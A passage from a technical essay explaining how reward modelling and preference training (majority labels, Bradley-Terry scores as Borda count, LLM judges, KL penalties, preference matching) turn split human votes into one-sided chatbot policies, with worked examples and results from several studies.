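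Another possible explanation is that split and unanimous pairs differ less than their labels suggest. Suppose 80% of people favour the better response in every pair. Panels of four would then be unanimous on 41% of pairs and split on the other 59%, purely because of who happened to be on each panel. A perfect reward model would predict 80% for both groups. Random labelling mistakes can also produce splits that don't reflect a real difference between pairs.

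This objection can't fully explain the results for the model trained on majority labels. If 80% had been the true share everywhere, the responses it preferred should have matched about 80% of individual votes, but they matched only 66%. The objection is harder to dismiss for the model trained on every label, because its confidence was about right on average. As noted earlier, however, some reward models can identify divided pairs better than chance, so the responses must contain some clue that the single score did not reflect.

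### Majority labels in later studies

Fang and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment on newer data. They trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on vote shares, starting from three Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 (a newer dataset from the makers of HelpSteer2) and PersonalLLM, in which the ten "annotators" of each pair are reward models. In the 3-billion-parameter models, majority labels produced larger score gaps than vote shares did, as the one-pair arithmetic predicts.

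They then tested the models on RewardBench and PPE-P, two public collections of response pairs for evaluating reward models. One of their measures was cross-entropy, the average loss from the egg example. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.693. The largest model trained on majority labels from MultiPref picked the right response on RewardBench 69% of the time, but it was so confident when it was wrong that its cross-entropy was 0.899, worse than always predicting 50%. The same model trained on vote shares got 0.584.

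The damage depended on the dataset. On HelpSteer2, the smallest model did marginally better with majority labels, at 0.582 against 0.596. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the choice of labels mattered much less there than on MultiPref. HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs, so majority voting erases less disagreement.

Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, which removed the most divided pairs from training, and they report no breakdown by how much annotators agreed. Their study can therefore only partly stand in for a replication. Their results confirm that majority labels inflate the score gap, but the finding that reward models are as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones still rests on Zhang and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024.

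The same problem occurs in hate speech classification, where no reward model is involved. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three workers saw some harm but disagreed about whether the post was hate speech or only offensive.

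The researchers trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels and the second from vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged their predictions. "Confidence when wrong" in the table is the average probability that a classifier gave to its chosen label when it mislabeled a post on the hate-or-offensive boundary.

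| Classifier | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Much of the drop of 22 points or more on disputed posts was probably unavoidable, although Muhumuza and colleagues treat it as a failure that none of the three methods repaired. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the majority label, which on a disputed post may rest on a two-to-one vote. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a post offensive and the rest would call it hate speech, a panel that splits two to one will have "offensive" as its majority label only 60% of the time. A classifier that correctly identified the more popular label would still be marked wrong the other 40% of the time, so an accuracy of 58% on such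 posts is close to the best possible.

The confidence column is better evidence about the labels. When the first two classifiers got a boundary post wrong, the label they chose had at most one of the three votes, yet the first gave it a probability of 0.71 and the second 0.65. Keeping the vote shares reduced this overconfidence by about six points but left most of it, and keeping every label had a similar effect on the reward models on HelpSteer2. The third classifier's figure is lower partly because it averages 106 outputs, and averaging outputs that contradict one another always pulls the result towards the middle.

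The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, so we can check whether they were careless. On boundary posts, 58% of annotator pairs who chose different labels shared at least half of their highlighted words, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes skimming an unlikely explanation for their disagreement, although it doesn't rule out a wrong click. Muhumuza and colleagues did not train any reward models, and they offer the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

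### Language models as judges

The same problem arises when developers replace the reward model with a language model that compares responses. This judge reads the prompt and both responses, then picks a winner or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the pairwise instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
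|---|---|---|
| High-agreement | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The pattern resembles that of the reward models. The judge named fewer winners when people had called the responses equal, especially on MultiPref, but on that dataset it named one as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner slightly less often on diverging pairs, but no less often on strongly diverging ones. The judge was instructed to say which response was better, not whether people would agree, and a person who prefers the short egg answer can reasonably name it as the winner while knowing that others would not.

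A judge's habits matter more than its decisiveness, because one judge may apply them to thousands of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues looked at diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which contains many requests that a chatbot might refuse. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and it called the rest ties. When both responses refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons against refusals that did not, while those that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of theirs. The study doesn't report which response most annotators preferred in these pairs, so the judge may have been following the majority. Either way, the judge will give lower marks to a developer who has decided that a short, plain refusal is the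 right response to such requests.

The judge had a similar preference among responses to unclear requests. On underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply fulfil, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of the request, and 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant.

To see whether this affects real benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues examined WildBench, which uses a language model as a judge to score responses to real user requests. They looked at the 50 prompts that one of their own models had rated most divisive. In 21 cases, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the judge scored compliance higher every time. In six cases, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and it scored lower in five of them. The sample was small and chosen to be divisive, but the scores favored the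 same kinds of responses as in the larger tests.

Studies outside chatbot evaluation suggest that language models contain more information about disagreement than a single verdict shows. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models label texts that three people had already labeled. The models disagreed much more on the texts that had divided the people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave language models questions about court opinions and let them answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain about questions on which the three human annotators agreed less.

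In both studies the models were labelling texts or answering questions about them, and people may disagree about an ambiguous passage for different reasons than they disagree about a chatbot's tone. Letting a model abstain also doesn't guarantee that it will flag disagreement. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could declare a tie, but on MultiPref it did so no more often for diverging pairs than for high-agreement ones. A panel of different models might do better than a single judge, since disagreement among the models could signal disagreement among people. Researchers could check this cheaply by running the 13-model comparison on MultiPref, where the human votes are already public.

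## How one score per response combines the votes of many people

With two responses to a prompt, a pair of scores can match any vote share. With three or more, each score has to fit several vote shares, and sometimes no set of scores fits them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which response gets the highest score in that case.

Their model gives each person a utility for each response, a number for how much that person values it. Utility depends on the response and on the hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who is judging, any lapse of attention, and the instruction the annotator was following. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that people made for helpfulness with others that they made for harmlessness.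 In any given context, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. A reward model can learn at most how often each response in a pair wins across all contexts, which is the vote share.

### Ranking by average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. The proof assumes that there are unlimited votes, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score.

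The result follows from how each pair changes the scores during training. The push on a response's score is its actual vote share minus its predicted share. The score stops moving when the pushes from all the response's comparisons cancel, which happens when its average predicted share equals its average actual share. A higher score means a higher predicted share against every opponent, so the response with the higher average actual share must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results, which predates the Bradley-Terry paper.

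Suppose the egg question has a third answer of medium length, which gives the two boiling times and adds that the eggs should go into cold water afterwards. The three beginners rank the answers long, medium, short. The two people at the stove rank them medium, short, long.

| Answer | Votes against long | Votes against medium | Votes against short | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
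| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The long answer beats each of its rivals three to two, but the medium answer has the highest Borda count and therefore the highest score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count half a win for each response against itself, which changes the figures to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but not the order.)

No three scores can reproduce these votes. To match the two 60% shares, the long answer would have to score 0.405 above each of the others. Medium and short would then have equal scores, although everybody prefers medium to short. The best fit puts medium 0.31 above long and long 1.24 above short. It predicts that 58% of people prefer medium to long, but only 40% do. The other two predictions are also off by about 18 points, and the two errors involving each answer cancel out.

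The long answer beats every other response by majority vote, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reward training can fail to choose such winners, one of the known weaknesses it inherits from Borda count.

Keeping only the majority label for each comparison changes the outcome. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on majority labels ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. The long answer wins two contests, the medium answer one and the short answer none. The same five people would therefore push a chatbot towards long answers if the developers kept only the winners, but towards medium ones if they kept every vote. The choice of loss function also affects the outcome. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches different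 loss functions to different voting rules and argues that developers should choose among them deliberately, since no rule has every desirable property.

### How the choice of candidates affects the winner

Nobody ranks the short egg answer first, but the medium answer scores highest only because it beats the short one so easily. If the developers had left the short answer out, the long answer would have beaten the medium one three to two and scored highest.

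How often each response appears also matters. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version of the theorem, in which the Borda count is a response's chance of beating a randomly sampled candidate. In the egg example, the medium answer comes first only if short answers make up more than a fifth of the candidates. The candidates usually come from a language model, so the mix of responses it produces can determine which group of annotators' preferences prevail.

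Near-duplicates cause the same problem, and a language model may write one answer in twenty slightly different forms. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of the others. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, though someone still has to decide when two responses count as similar.

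Real training only approximates the theorem's ideal case, because a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters and can't set each one independently. If each score could be set independently, a response that everybody prefers to another would always score higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that even this basic guarantee can fail when developers train only a final layer on top of fixed features. The same few weights must then fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may score a unanimous pair in the wrong order.

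### Votes and average benefit

A common goal is to choose the response with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content.

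Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 (−0.8 + 2), but users vote four to one against it. The reward model learns to score the response that mentions the grant 1.386 lower than the one that doesn't, and it would learn the same gap if the poorer students gained 1,000.

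Borda count ignores the size of the gain because it uses only each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's rankings. The 60% of people who are beginners rank the long egg answer above all its rivals, and the 40% who are at the stove rank it below all of them, so its average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The scores can misrank responses even when most people prefer the one with the higher average utility in every pair. In another example from the paper, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. Yet B gets the highest score, because 90% of people prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

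They also trained a reward model on simulated votes. Each response was a number between 0 and 1. For responses below 0.8, everyone's utility equalled the number. For responses of 0.8 or more, half of the people had utility equal to twice the number and the other half had zero utility, so average utility still equalled the number. The response 0.95 therefore has higher average utility than 0.75, but it has a lower Borda count (about 0.53, compared with 0.85). The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

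A better training method can't always solve this, because the votes may not contain the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two hypothetical populations. In both, people compare two responses, the first of which is worth 0 to everyone.

| Population | Second response's utility for one half | Its utility for the other half | Average | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50–50 |
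| Second | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50–50 |

The second response is better on average in the first population and worse in the second. Both populations produce identical votes, even with unlimited data, so any method that always turns the same votes into the same scores must be wrong about at least one population. We could distinguish the populations with numerical ratings if everyone used the scale the same way.

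Each person's utility for a response is the population's average plus that person's deviation from it. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average utility. Random mistakes that are equally likely on every response meet this condition, but deviations on divisive pairs usually don't. In the grant example, people's deviations are −2.2 or +8.8 for the grant information and zero for the alternative, so the distributions differ and the result doesn't apply.

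### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward training has the same weakness. Suppose two of the three beginners falsely claim to prefer the short egg answer to the medium one. The medium answer's share of the votes against the short one then falls from 100% to 60%, and its Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The long answer, which is the two beginners' favourite, stays at 0.6 and wins, even though they lied only about the other two answers.

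To manipulate their votes, people need to care about the result and have some idea of how others will vote. A paid annotator who sees random pairs has little reason to try, but an organised group of users might if the developers train on feedback from a public chatbot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence proposed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the Median-of-MLEs, which leaves annotators little to gain from manipulation.

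### How much average utility training can lose

The grant example shows that training can choose a worse response, but not how bad the loss can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio:

distortion = highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained policy

Distortion measures the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that every population gets the highest average utility it could have had, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets half of that.

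Their bounds assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of votes is unlimited, and that each person votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(person prefers X to Y) = σ(s × (person's utility for X − person's utility for Y))

Here s measures how reliably people vote for what they prefer. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, at which a person chooses the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time.

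The last assumption helps a great deal, because it lets the strength of preferences affect the votes. To fit the grant example to the 0-to-1 scale, suppose the grant information is worth 1 to poorer students and 0 to richer ones, while the other content is worth 0 to poorer students and 0.1 to richer ones. With s at 4.6, 99% of poorer students vote for the grant information, and so do 39% of richer students, because they hardly care. The grant information then gets 51% of the vote instead of 20%, so training correctly favors it. The small retest described earlier also suggests that slight preferences produce noisier votes. But if people reliably vote for whatever suits them slightly better, s is large and the guarantees below become weak.

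Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy on the vote shares without computing scores. The goal is a policy whose responses would win, on average, at least half of the votes against the responses of any other policy. For the egg question, that policy always gives the long answer. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each of the three some of the time. At s = 4.6, the bounds are as follows.

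| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 | Can grow exponentially with s |

The lower bound in the first row comes from a population whose votes carry no information. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When s is 4.6, every pair splits 50–50, because the few people who reliably vote for the special response offset everyone else's slight lean against it. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the votes.

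RLHF does worse with a KL limit because the comparisons don't match the policy. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a response that the starting policy almost never writes. The limit keeps training from making that response common, which leaves only two others to choose between. Their scores depend mainly on how they did against the first response, and the one with far lower average utility can score higher. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited. Researchers don't yet know how bad RLHF can get when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself. Many projects fall in between, as when Stiennon and colleagues mixed model outputs with human-written summaries.

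Worst cases may also be rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one vote per person and assumed that people always vote for the coffee they rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. Even so, Nash learning's distortion averaged only 1.28 in whichever of six overlapping groups it served worst. Choosing a coffee at random did better by this measure, at 1.12, because Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The study didn't test RLHF, and people probably have less at stake in coffee than in college grants.

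### The case for Borda count

The egg example supports Borda count as much as it counts against it. Everybody ranks the medium answer first or second, while two of the five people rank the long answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and it tends to rank polarising responses lower. A developer who wants one chatbot for everybody could reasonably prefer this to majority rule, and to Nash learning, which would always give the people at the stove the long answer. The usual criticism is that favouring broad acceptability rewards blandness. Blandness matters little in an answer about boiling eggs, but it matters a good deal in poems, because some people may love the same responses that others can't stand.

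Average utility isn't obviously a better goal. Suppose that 20% of users want the chatbot to insult a religious minority and would gain 10 units each, while the other 80% would lose 1. These are the same numbers as in the grant example, so anyone who wants to maximise the average must also approve of the insults. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Asking people how strongly they feel also invites exaggeration, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that ratings are often inconsistent. Some researchers instead propose objectives that protect the worst-off group, but these require knowing what the groups are.

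However, Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two candidates. With more, it can favour a compromise only if one is among them. When all the candidates come from one model, they may all lean the same way, so that none is a compromise.

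## How a score gap becomes a one-sided policy

A reward model that has learned the egg vote perfectly scores the long answer 0.405 above the short one, which corresponds to a 60–40 vote. A policy trained on that score usually won't match the 60% share and may give the long answer almost every time, because reinforcement learning maximizes reward and the KL penalty is normally too weak to keep the policy near the vote share.

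### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose the long and short egg answers are the only possible responses, and training moves a little probability from the short one to the long one. The average score rises by that probability times the score gap. The KL penalty also changes, by the same probability times

β × [log(long's probability ÷ its starting probability) − log(short's probability ÷ its starting probability)]

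The move pays as long as the gap is larger than this expression. At the best policy the two are equal, and rearranging gives

odds of long to short = starting odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

With more than two responses, the same formula holds for every pair.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, e^gap equals the odds in the vote, which are three to two, or 1.5, for the eggs. The best policy therefore raises the vote odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table is for a starting model that gives each answer half of the time.

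| β | Policy for a gap of 0.405 (60–40 vote) | Policy for a gap of 1.386 (80–20 vote) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 (60%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 (69%) | 16 to 1 (94%) |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 (98%) | About a million to 1 (99.9999%) |
| 0.01 | About 4 × 10^17 to 1 | About 2 × 10^60 to 1 |

The penalty has little effect at β = 0.1 because its maximum is small. A policy that starts from even odds and ends up always giving the long answer incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069, while its average score rises by half the gap, or 0.203.

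A perfectly calibrated reward model therefore doesn't prevent a one-sided policy. An inflated gap makes the policy more one-sided, but correcting it may make little difference that users would notice. On diverging MultiPref pairs, Zhang and colleagues found an average gap of 1.37 with majority labels and 0.68 with every label. At β = 0.1 and even starting odds, those gaps produce odds of about 900,000 to one and about 900 to one, respectively, in favor of the higher-scoring response.

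The best policy also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gives the long egg answer one time in ten, the best policy gives it 14% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, whatever the annotators think of its answers. At β = 0.1, the policy would match the 60–40 vote only if the starting odds were about 1 to 38 against the long answer. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states a more general condition, that training reproduces a target distribution only if the scores equal β times the log ratio of the target to the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. Annotators who pick the better of two answers have no reason to produce scores like that.

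DPO has the same best policy, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, which makes it easier to overfit. With a single majority label, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so no β keeps the odds finite. Raheja and Pochhi also describe a variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss with a fixed target margin. In their version, training on a majority label at β = 0.1 moves even odds to about 22,000 to one. Training on all five egg votes instead moves them to about 7 to one, or 88%. That is milder than DPO's 58 to one but still well above the vote share.

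This concentration leaves people who lost the vote worse off. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a reward that adds up several criteria with fixed weights. When β is small, the policy concentrates on the responses that are best under those weights. Anyone whose weights favour a different response, such as a cook at the stove who puts brevity first, then does worse than if the developers had kept a range of candidates and used that person's weights to choose among them afterwards.

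All these figures describe the policy that training moves towards. As with reward models, early stopping and shared parameters may make actual policies less extreme.

### Picking the best of several samples

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling n responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. If long and short answers are equally likely and every long answer scores higher, they keep a short answer only when all n samples are short. They keep a long answer 94% of the time with four samples and 99.998% of the time with sixteen.

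This calculation does not depend on the size of the gap. A response that 51% of people prefer wins as often as one that 99% prefer, so correcting an inflated gap does not change the result. If only a tenth of the samples are long, sixteen samples still produce a long answer 81% of the time.

Real scores also vary with the wording of the same kind of answer, which weakens the effect. Suppose the scores of long and short answers each have a standard deviation of 1, and long answers score 0.405 higher on average. If long and short answers are equally likely to be sampled, the highest-scoring of sixteen samples is long about 67% of the time. The result is one-sided only when the gap is large compared with the other variation in scores.

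### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for a policy that virtually disregards minority preferences. They note that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a response that 51% of people prefer would take all of the probability. Their main concern, however, is the starting model itself. If that model gives a response zero probability, no finite score gap can raise that probability.

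They measured how extreme the starting odds are by sampling pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two responses were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' predictions were spread much more evenly. They suspect response length is the cause, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

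This measurement probably overstates the problem, since it compares two exact wordings. There are far more ways to word a long answer to the egg question than a short one. A model might give long answers half the time even though each one is millions of times rarer than "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one."

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a different term:

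reward = score − log(probability of the response under the policy)

The added term is larger for rarer responses, and its average is the policy's entropy, so training now favours variety as well as high scores. Moving probability from the short egg answer to the long one pays until the gap equals the log of the odds between them. At the best policy,

odds of long to short = e^gap

which is exactly the vote odds if the reward model is calibrated. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They prove that no other term achieves it, apart from additions that don't affect the best policy. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the starting model doesn't help, because the starting odds remain in the formula.

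The KL penalty equals β × log(policy probability) − β × log(starting probability), so its first term is already of this kind. Preference matching raises the weight on that term from β to 1 and drops the second term.

A policy that matches the reward model doesn't always match the annotators' preferences. With the best-fitting scores for the three-candidate egg question, a preference-matching policy would give the medium answer 51% of the time, the long one 38% and the short one 11%. Yet 60% of the annotators ranked the long answer first, and everyone preferred the medium answer to the short one. Any error in the scores also carries over to the policy, including a gap that majority labels have inflated.

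#### What preference matching achieved in practice

The pure version failed in the experiments. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and without the starting model in the formula, little besides the reward model's scores keeps the policy from producing them. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability and generally indicates fluent writing. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 with the KL penalty to 2,344 with the pure version. On Llama-2-7B, it rose only from 5.5 to 7.2.

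They therefore used the new term only for responses with a high enough probability under the starting model, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. To measure success, they sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's prediction. A perfect match gives zero. The table shows the β = 1 runs, with the best cut-off for each model.

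| Model and method | Divergence from reward model | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

Xiao and colleagues summarise the improvement as 29% to 41%. The 41% comes from OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, where they divided the scores by β before training, so the policy was matching a preference based on score gaps ten times larger than the original ones. At β = 1, the improvement on OPT-1.3B was 24%.

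The match was also still poor. Both preference-matching policies had a divergence above 0.69, the value that would result if a reward model's scores implied an even split on every pair and a policy put all its probability on one response in each. This is perhaps because the measure compares exact wordings of different lengths.

Responses more than doubled in length, a drawback for a method meant to account for people who want short answers. The entropy figures fell, even though the added term rewards entropy. They look like per-token averages, in which case a longer response could have lower entropy per token and still vary more as a whole. Xiao and colleagues compared the policies only with the reward model, not with human votes, so the experiments don't show that any group of people was better served.

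Slocum and colleagues propose a less drastic change, which they call Soft Preference Learning. They split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own coefficient, α for variety and β for closeness to the starting model. The best policy is then

odds of long to short = (vote odds)^(1/α) × (starting odds)^(β/α)

Setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the vote odds stay the same and the starting odds have little effect on the policy. If the starting model gave the long egg answer 10% of the time, the policy would give it 55% of the time.

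In experiments with Mistral-7B models trained this way, variety rose with α, but quality eventually fell. The best results came from values between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality. One demonstration set α to 0.2, twice β. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, that setting would still turn a 60–40 vote into an 88–12 split in the policy's answers.

### Measurements on trained models

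Zhang and colleagues inferred from their reward models that policies would come to favour one side, but didn't train any policies. Other researchers have measured policies directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which language models trained by RLHF with the usual KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

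Finished chatbots are poor evidence about the cause, though, because developers do much more than train on comparisons. They choose the example answers that the model first learns to imitate, and they may set rules, such as offering no opinion on elections, that narrow the answers regardless of what annotators prefer. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base models and their post-trained versions continue the same opening text, and concludes that post-training moves the writing away from ordinary human text. The comparison holds the prompt and model family constant but treats all of post-training as one step.

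Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how output diversity changed at each stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using the distance between their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The Think version of Olmo 3 reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

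| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

In both versions, most of the loss came before the model had seen any preference pairs. The Think examples came from two other language models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source probably caused the steep drop. DPO removed much more from the version that had more left to lose. A GPT model had judged some of the Instruct pairs, so even the 23 points can't be attributed to human majorities.

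The answers became less varied in meaning, not in wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a much wider vocabulary than the base model, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM's value-laden questions, it lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its 16 answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was a range of views or incoherence. The Instruct model's answers contradicted one another less. These results don't show whose views disappeared.

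Another set of models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model with no KL penalty, kept 93% of that model's diversity. This can happen even though the formula predicts total concentration when β is zero, because a program that checks answers can give every correct answer the same score, leaving no gap to amplify. These models were also far less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school maths problems against 93% for Think.

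#### Isolating the effect of preference

Yuan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference. They trained Qwen and Llama models to imitate answers that people had written and voted on at Reddit and StackExchange, either weighting all answers equally or giving more weight to popular ones. Everything else stayed the same. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the models assigned lower probability to unseen human answers under the strongest preference weighting than under equal weighting.

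Favouring the unpopular answers had the same effect. Randomly shuffling the weights among the answers to each question also had this effect in all forty runs. Unequal weights alone therefore make a model cover less of what people write, and preferences determine which answers become more likely. This agrees with the theory, in which any non-constant score moves the best policy away from a starting model that already matches the target.

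They also ran DPO on pairs of these human-written answers. When they had first trained the model to imitate the human answers, DPO moved its responses further from human ones in all four cases. When they started from the ordinary chatbot, DPO moved its responses closer in three of four, probably because both answers in every pair were examples of human writing. Most real training would lack this benefit because a language model writes both answers. Yuan and colleagues measured resemblance to human answers in general and didn't check whether the answers that a particular minority preferred became rarer.

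Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty itself by training their DPO and Soft Preference Learning models from the same starting model on the same data. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model more overconfident, and raising α reversed this without lowering accuracy. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name, and raising α increased the variety.

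Some measurements show little narrowing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models before and after alignment on opinion questions and everyday moral dilemmas. For most models, the diversity of the text associated with each value fell only slightly or stayed about the same. On the dilemmas, it barely changed for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and fell slightly for OLMo and Qwen2. According to the paper, earlier work had found much larger losses of diversity among answers to a single query. A model may give nearly the same answer whenever it is asked one question, yet draw on a wide range of arguments across many questions.

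These studies show that preference training can narrow a policy, but that in at least one modern pipeline it was not the largest cause of the narrowing. None of them measures how a known split vote affects the policy. A direct test would be to train policies on MultiPref and compare how often each gives the kind of answer the minority chose.

### When one answer is better than a mix

For many prompts, everybody would want the policy to amplify the majority. Suppose all annotators would prefer the correct answer to a medical question after careful reading, but 20% of the votes go to a wrong one because people skimmed. A policy that matched the votes would give the wrong answer to one patient in five, while one trained with the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1 would give it to about one in a million.

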